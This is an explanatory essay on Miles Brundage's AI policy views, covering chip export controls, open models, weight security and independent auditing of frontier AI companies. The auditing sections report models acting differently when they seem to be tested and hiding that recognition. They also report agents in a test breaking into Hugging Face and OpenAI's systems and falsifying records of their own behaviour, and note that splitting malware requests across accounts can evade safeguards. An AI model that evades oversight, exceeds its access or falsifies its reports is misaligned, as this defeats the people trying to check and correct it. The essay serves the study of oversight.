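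Brundage told Schneider that the United States should be able to let China use AI for economic growth and other beneficial purposes while keeping some technology out of military hands, which he preferred to a total cutoff. That would take detailed agreements, tools such as trackers on chips, and a Commerce Department with enough staff to manage them. He said the department could "barely turn around rules" in response to Nvidia's latest chips. Without the agreements, tools and staff, he said, the choice was between letting Nvidia sell whatever it liked and cutting China off completely.

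He had made the same complaint in his departure post. He asked Congress to fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls, so that someone in government would have "some idea" where advanced chips went after export. He also quoted a paper he had worked on, which argued that computing hardware is a good target for policy because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a hostile account of American chip policy, traces the idea partly to a 2018 report that Brundage co-wrote, so he has some responsibility for the approach he wants to refine.

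The H200 programme, with its individual licences and conditions, was a crude version of what Brundage asked for, and it shows how difficult such licensing is. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the bureau's head pressed staff to approve sales faster. More staff would help with the checking but would not remove that pressure. A tracker can show where a chip is, but not whether it is being used to design medicines or missiles.

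### A middle position on open models

DeepSeek released R1's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware could run or modify it. Brundage called himself "an open-source moderate." He thought many models should be open and that it would be a mistake for the US government either to cut off open releases or to promise them unconditional support forever. If a small, highly capable model could help the armed forces of China, Russia or North Korea, he thought the decision to release it should not be left solely to "someone like Mark Zuckerberg," whose company, Meta, had released many open models.

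His reason was that society had not yet built its defences. Websites lacked lasting ways to tell people from AI, software had many security flaws, and governments were poorly prepared for a pandemic started with AI's help. Once those defences existed, he could imagine "letting it rip." He thought a future with open models might favour the West, since the Chinese government might be less comfortable with models that users could retrain to depart from the Party line.

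For the same reason, he doubted that DeepSeek's commitment to openness would last. So far it has. DeepSeek has kept releasing its models, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. But nine days before that speech, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Brundage was probably right about the government, though his doubts about DeepSeek were premature.

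Kimi K3 is a good example of what worried him. CAISI reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it when British and American government testers asked it to develop software exploits and attempt hacking operations. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open models in 2026 have been about four months behind the best closed ones, which leaves little time to fix software before models with the same abilities are free to download.

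### Slowing China while cooperating with it

Three months before he defended chip controls on ChinaTalk, Brundage used his departure post to reject the idea that democracies should race autocracies such as China to build AI. He thought this zero-sum attitude made developers more likely to cut corners on safety and security, because each would assume that its rivals were doing so and could not check. He thought it also made an attack on Taiwan more likely, because the island is central to the supply of AI chips.

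Brundage wanted Western governments and companies to find a way to develop AI that other countries would not see as a threat to their safety or their regimes' survival. He thought the West would very likely stay well ahead of China, but that autocratic countries still had enough "gas in the tank" to build very sophisticated systems, so "cooperation will be essential." He knew many people would find this naive.

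In the same post, he asks for more money for the agency that enforces the controls, so he did not change his mind between October and January. It is harder to say whether the two positions are compatible.

The best case that chip controls are compatible with avoiding a reckless race starts from the difference between having a lead and racing. A country with a two-year lead can delay a model for more testing, but it may feel unable to if its lead is only two months. By that logic, controls reduce the pressure to cut corners. The United States and China also don't need equal numbers of chips to cooperate on safety. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while Washington restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) argues that getting better at AI safety matters far more than whether the two countries agree to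 do the same things.

The best argument against the chip controls starts from Brundage's concession to Schneider that the Biden administration had been somewhat disingenuous in presenting them as narrowly military. He said the United States also benefited from having a stronger AI sector than China's, through economic growth and faster innovation. Chinese leaders who heard that would have good reason to see American AI policy as a threat, a perception he had hoped to avoid. The controls might also make Taiwan less safe, because if China can't buy the island's best chips, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories.

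The extra time is also worth little unless companies use it for safety work. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that American AI companies cite China as the reason they can't slow down, although the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. If so, holding China back won't make them more careful. Anthropic, one of those companies, wants tighter controls so that democracies can "lock in" a commanding lead. Brundage also defends chip controls, but this reason for them is close to the attitude he warned about.

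His two positions are compatible only if the controls are narrow enough, and their purpose limited enough, for Beijing to believe they aren't meant to hold China back. By his own account, the United States lacked the capacity to run such controls. He also didn't tell Schneider what China could do to get them loosened, and China has little reason to cooperate if nothing it does will loosen them. Any agreement would need a way for each side to check the other's compliance without either side exposing its secrets, a problem Brundage has since taken up in his work on auditing.

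### Protecting model weights

A lead in chips helps less if a rival can steal the models trained on them. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of compute, but the finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy without doing the training. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who studied the problem at the research organisation RAND, says that securing a system against determined, well-funded attackers is "really, really hard."

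Theft would not wipe out the whole advantage, because the thief would still need chips to run many copies of the model. Brundage made the same point about a hypothetical, perfectly distilled model. China would gain much more from stolen weights if it also had plenty of chips, so lab security and export controls support each other.

Brundage discussed securing model weights with Chris Rohlf, a security engineer at Meta, on the CSIS podcast in June 2025. CSIS's timed outline lists about 28 minutes on the topic, twice as long as on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. It then lists about five minutes on "the debate over 'AI security doomerism,'" presumably the view that the labs can't hope to keep determined attackers out. The outline doesn't include either guest's position, so it can't be used to tell where they disagreed. Rohlf's views on protecting weights also can't be inferred from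 Meta's reputation for giving its own away.

The episode ended with a discussion of how policymakers could give companies stronger incentives to secure their systems. Brundage had argued in his departure post that companies need such incentives because their interests differ from society's, and that regulation can narrow the difference. If a lab's model weights are stolen, the lab loses some business, but the government loses much of the benefit of its chip controls and everyone else is exposed to whatever the thief does with the model.

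## Why AI companies should be audited by outsiders

Brundage told Fortune in January 2026 that he founded AVERI because AI companies write their own rules. The leading companies test their models and publish reports, sometimes with outside help, but they choose the tests and decide what to report. Independent laboratories check vacuum cleaner batteries for fire risk, he said, but customers who buy access to a frontier model mostly have to take the company's word.

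Brundage's argument starts from a conflict of interest. A company that releases a model early gets the revenue, while much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people. Outsiders can't tell from what the company publishes whether a model is safe, because many of the relevant facts are confidential. Sometimes there is good reason for this, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help people get around it. Rival companies can't check either, so Brundage fears that a race would lead them to skimp on safety.

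Audits would let each company see that its rivals were keeping to common standards. That would be enough to keep companies careful only if each preferred to be careful as long as the others were. A company that gains from cutting corners whatever its rivals do would also have to face a penalty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the paper published with AVERI's launch, recognises part of this problem, warning that if only some companies agree to audits, they bear the costs and the public is still exposed to risks from the rest.

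Brundage already wanted outside audits when he worked at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he traces the institute to an earlier "megapaper" that proposed third-party auditing and connected it to the danger of an AI arms race. This is apparently *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which he co-wrote in 2020. He now has a detailed plan, with levels of assurance and estimated prices, and an organisation to promote it.

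The evidence companies need to provide has also changed. They could once argue that a model was too weak to help anyone do serious harm, and an outsider could test that claim by using the model. According to TBPN Digest's summary of his interview, Brundage said companies now increasingly have to show that their safeguards work. Some of those safeguards, such as systems that look for groups of fraudulent accounts, are hard to examine from outside.

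### What makes it an audit

A benchmark score shows how a model did on a particular set of questions. Outside red teamers' findings depend on their skill and on what the company lets them try. The company's own testers have the best access but the least credibility. In an audit, independent reviewers use confidential information to check a company's claims or compare its practices with a standard. They choose their own methods and state how confident they are.

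An outside auditor could vouch for the quality of a company's private tests without publishing them. The auditor could do this with BenchRisk, a benchmark for judging benchmarks that Sean McGregor, Brundage's colleague at AVERI, helped create.

Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest of the company. The company may be using a more dangerous model internally, like the unreleased ones that Axios described in November. It may relax a filter the week after the audit. Its public product may be secure while its model weights are poorly guarded, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters. Attackers can also split a request for malware into harmless-looking pieces and send them from several accounts, so that no single request is one the model should refuse.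 To judge these risks, auditors need to know about the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models.

### One claim at four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tell readers how much an audit can establish. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
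|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal records, samples of logs, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden systems |
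| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and any decision or process of concern | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating; compromised chips |

Suppose a company claims its safeguards stop people from using its AI for cyberattacks. At AAL-1, auditors might spend three weeks attacking one system, first with the filters off to learn what the model can do and then with them on. If no attack gets past the filters, the auditors can report that they found no way past the safeguards in three weeks. They would rely on the company's word for most other things.

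At AAL-2, auditors would also repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it had picked flattering results. They would confirm that customers were getting the same system the auditors had tested, and interview staff to find out whether the company had followed its release policy. They could then say that the safeguards worked as described and that the company had kept its own rules for this release.

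An AAL-3 audit could support the claim for the company as a whole. Auditors would monitor its systems for years and withdraw or downgrade their certificate if, say, someone weakened a filter. They could also account for the company's computing power to rule out a large secret training run that might have produced a model with no safeguards.

At AAL-4, auditors assume the company is trying to fool them. Several teams work independently, check the hardware for tampering, arrive unannounced and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The paper proposes this level for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

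They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately and that AAL-2 could follow by mid-year. The higher levels, which offer the strongest guarantees in Brundage's plan, still require research. With prompt investment, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

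### The Volkswagen problem

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. The description of Brundage's *Scaling Laws* interview with Rozenshtein uses the phrase "Volkswagen problem" for the difficulty of protecting AI safety tests from deception. It doesn't include his explanation, but a comparable deception would be for an AI company to give auditors a more cautious version of a model than its customers get. The checks at AAL-2 should normally catch this.

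A model that behaves differently when tested is harder to deal with, because it may do so without anyone at the company intending it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the user, as older ones sometimes had. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," said Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

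Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that this doesn't reveal problems before they happen. Auditors will probably need both tests and samples of real use, since tests can be run before a release and samples can show whether the tests were realistic.

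The most serious technical objection to Brundage's plan is that AI systems could undermine the audits. In January he and his co-authors thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being capable of the very sophisticated scheming this would take. In July, OpenAI's agents were trying to falsify the records of their own behaviour.

### What one investigation took

OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Brundage does not appear to have given an interview about the incident, but the investigation shows what it takes to carry out the kind of scrutiny he wants.

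METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They planned to spend two days there but went back twice, for six days in total, to ask more questions and get more complete records. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

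Three people could not read all this, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, point out that METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for more capacity. Its limit rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens, or pieces of text, per minute. The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale, so the investigators couldn't fully trust the records they were studying.

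METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Without counting wages, that is already within AVERI's estimate of the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. A routine audit should need less analysis than an attack by hundreds of agents, but AVERI's estimate may still be too low for companies whose agents produce this much text.

OpenAI also set the investigation's limits. The investigators could not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to fix the problems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR praised the company's openness and stood by its own findings.

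But METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. This is good evidence for Brundage's claim that scrutiny shouldn't depend on a company's goodwill. The newsletter Platformer noted that nobody had required OpenAI to make this much detail public. The Decoder reported that METR had already called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the investigations.

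### Insurers, customers and investors

Brundage thinks several groups could push AI companies to accept audits. Businesses might refuse to buy an unaudited model. Investors might want to know what risks they are taking on, especially if AI companies go public and shareholders can sue when the share price falls. Insurers might demand audits before covering AI companies or the businesses that depend on them. According to TBPN Digest, he thinks private incentives, particularly from insurers, create stronger pressure for good audits than regulation alone.

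An insurer has a reason to want an accurate audit, because it pays if the auditor misses something. A company that pays for its own audit may just want a clean report. But insurance works best for losses that are common enough to price and small enough to pay. A catastrophe could cost more than the AI company and its insurer have between them, so neither would bear the full cost. Some insurers are moving to exclude harm from AI altogether.

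In their paper, Brundage and his co-authors are more cautious about markets than he seems to have been on TBPN. They think insurance best suits the everyday risks of using AI. They also note that some frontier developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, have little interest in selling to businesses, so customer pressure won't affect them.

One of AVERI's donors, the AI Underwriting Company, would benefit if audits became a normal condition of insurance. It insures AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check, and two of its staff co-wrote the auditing paper. The company is therefore not a neutral source on the demand for audits, though that doesn't make the argument for them wrong. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, and Brundage wrote that no donor provided a majority of the funding.

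AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI developers, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it credits to use their models. METR's bill shows that such credits can be worth a lot. AVERI is a think tank and plans only pilot audits, so it has less reason than a commercial auditor to flatter a particular company. But it influences audit standards, and lenient standards would suit all five companies.

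Commercial auditors will have a harder time staying independent. Enron's collapse showed what can happen when auditors rely on a few large clients. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may count as a threat to the auditor's independence. An auditor with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there are few frontier AI companies, though it could take clients from elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they assess. They also proposed a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States set up for financial auditing after Enron.

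### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main state laws on frontier AI safety. According to the AVERI paper, both fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. Neither covers harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

The larger problem is that existing AI laws contain few substantive standards. They generally require companies to have safety and security policies, but in some places those policies need not be detailed or strict. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a weak policy, so an audit requirement would achieve little without better standards. Brundage discussed the weaknesses of both laws on *Scaling Laws*, though the episode description doesn't list them.

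The paper suggests that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. It proposes leaving most of the auditing to private firms under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI oversight.

Politicians have since become more interested in outside audits. California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would place outside evaluators in AI companies, and OpenAI supports it.

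### Access without the power to change anything

Companies have also begun to invite evaluators in before any law requires it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving them access similar to that of the company's own risk teams, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Chiodo agreed that auditors need to talk to staff, because even a million documents can be useless. But he and Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, warned Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it harder to criticise them. Brundage and his co-authors propose waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditing jobs, which would help with conflicts of interest over future employment but wouldn't stop auditors from becoming friends with the staff.

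Before OpenAI's programme began, two former OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, also complained about the progress of outside audits, as Roose and Newton reported in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (2026). Balesni and Korbak say the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with the AI research organisations METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Researchers complained that it fell far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the pilot didn't give them the employee-level access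 Altman had pledged. Because the pledge was voluntary, OpenAI could decide how much of it to carry out.

Even with full access, evaluators would have no power over what a company does next. In September, Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) repeats the remark and notes that she cited the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) similarly argues that audits produce information that other people have to act on.

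Brundage would probably accept this, since his paper describes auditing as a complement to regulation and calls for strong incentives to meet the standards. His plan relies on others to act on the findings, such as a customer who cancels a contract, an insurer who raises the premium, or a regulator who can order a company to fix the problem. Until they do, a company could publish a critical audit and carry on as before.

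Bogen also co-wrote a CDT paper warning that companies might capture their auditors and that audit rules could protect large companies from smaller competitors. It points out that industry proposals focus on catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. AVERI's scope also includes addiction and self-harm, but none of its four risk categories is specifically about discrimination.
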